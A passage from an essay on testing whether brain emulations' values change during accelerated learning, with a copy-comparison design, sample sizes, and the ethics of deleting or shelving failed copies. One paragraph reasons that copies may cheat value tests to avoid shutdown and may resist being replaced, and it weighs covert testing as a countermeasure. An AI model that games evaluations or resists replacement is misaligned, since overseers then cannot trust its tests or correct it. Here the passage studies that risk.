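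Even a perfect F would not distinguish growth from corruption, because F only sets how strongly a value resists change. If her coffee synapse has an F of 9, migraines worth −1 lower its value only from 1 to 0.8, while an F of 0.1 lets it fall to −0.82. Engineers can make the springs for food loose and those for honesty stiff. But a spring that stops a negotiator from coming to like lying would resist just as strongly as Huck came to care about Jim.

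### Comparing copies

Emulation allows a direct test that nobody could run on a biological brain. Engineers save a copy of her before the course, then start two more copies from that save. They teach one with the mask and the other by ordinary practice, and compare both with the original on choices, moral judgements and what her friends say about them. The friends shouldn't know which copy they are talking to.

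| Masked copy | Copy taught by ordinary practice | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same values | Same values | The course was harmless, or the test is too blunt |
| Same values | Changed | The mask helped |
| Changed | Same values | The mask or the faster learning did harm |
| Changed | Changed | The course changes people, and the mask didn't prevent it |

In the third case, engineers wouldn't know whether to blame the freezing or the raised plasticity. Another copy, with raised plasticity but nothing frozen, would help separate the two effects. The copy taught by ordinary practice also needs more time, perhaps years for Mandarin. During those years she would have many other experiences that could change her, so a difference between the copies might have little to do with how they learned.

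Engineers need to compare several copies of each kind, because even identical copies come to differ by chance. Suppose the number of changed answers out of 200 varies between copies with a standard deviation of 2. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that the mask adds two changed answers on average, engineers need about 16 copies taught each way. To detect an average of one extra changed answer, they need about 64 each way.

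If the masked copies differ too much, the engineers go back to the save. They should always compare with the first save, not the most recent one. If they accept five changed answers after each course and reset the baseline every time, the emulation could change as many as 60 of its 200 answers over 12 courses without failing a test.

This test would miss some changes. A value that matters once in ten years probably won't come up during the test, and a change might take longer to appear than the engineers are willing to wait. If the scan itself altered her, every copy would share the change, including the one they use as the standard, so they would need to test the biological person too.

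The copies also have a reason to cheat, since each may guess that the engineers will shut her down if her answers have changed. A copy whose values have changed may not want to be replaced by someone who doesn't share them. Testing her when she thinks she is alone might catch the cheating, but it means deceiving her. Emma's makers deceive her on a large scale, repeatedly convincing her that she has escaped into the real world. The original could agree in advance to some deception, but such tests would work less well on copies who remember agreeing.

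Goertzel proposes a harsher test for AI systems: copy a system into a sandbox, delete a goal or the memories behind it, and time how long the goal takes to return. He thinks this is still acceptable for today's early systems. Doing it to a human emulation would mean injuring a copy of a person to see whether, for example, her honesty returns.

### What is owed to the copies

Reverting to the save replaces the copy that failed the test, and that copy is a person. If she spent three years learning Mandarin, she has three years of memories and friendships that the saved copy lacks. Bradley and Saad argue that deleting a copy outright destroys a person, which ordinary morality treats as a serious wrong unless something like self-defence excuses it. They also reject self-defence as an excuse for developers who knowingly created the danger.

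One reply is that the woman who agreed to the scan survives as long as one copy runs. Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one* quotes a paper by Cerullo, who argues that personal identity can branch into several copies, each continuous with the original. But even if he is right, that doesn't help the copy who is about to lose her three years and may not regard the others as herself.

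The benefits to the surviving copy don't settle the matter either. Bradley and Saad argue that pleasure can't make up for the harms done to Emma when the pleasure and the harms fall in different lives. A thief doesn't repair the wrong by giving a present to a stranger. If the copies are separate people, letting one keep the chemistry it learned doesn't compensate those the engineers deleted to make sure it was safe.

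Engineers could instead store the failed copies, which is cheap and reversible, but a stored person can do nothing, not even ask to be restarted. They could also keep the copies running, perhaps slowly to save money. At a tenth of normal speed, a copy would see her friends age ten years for every year she experienced. Gizmodo's article raises the question of whether an emulation has a right to run in real time so that she can take part in ordinary society.

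The fairest arrangement is probably to promise every copy before the test that she can go on living at normal speed, whatever the result. That would also remove much of her reason to cheat. But a test with 16 copies taught each way would leave 32 people to keep running, which would be expensive. They would all remember the same childhood and might all consider themselves married to the same man. Engineers who can't afford this could run fewer copies, but then they would miss smaller changes in her values.
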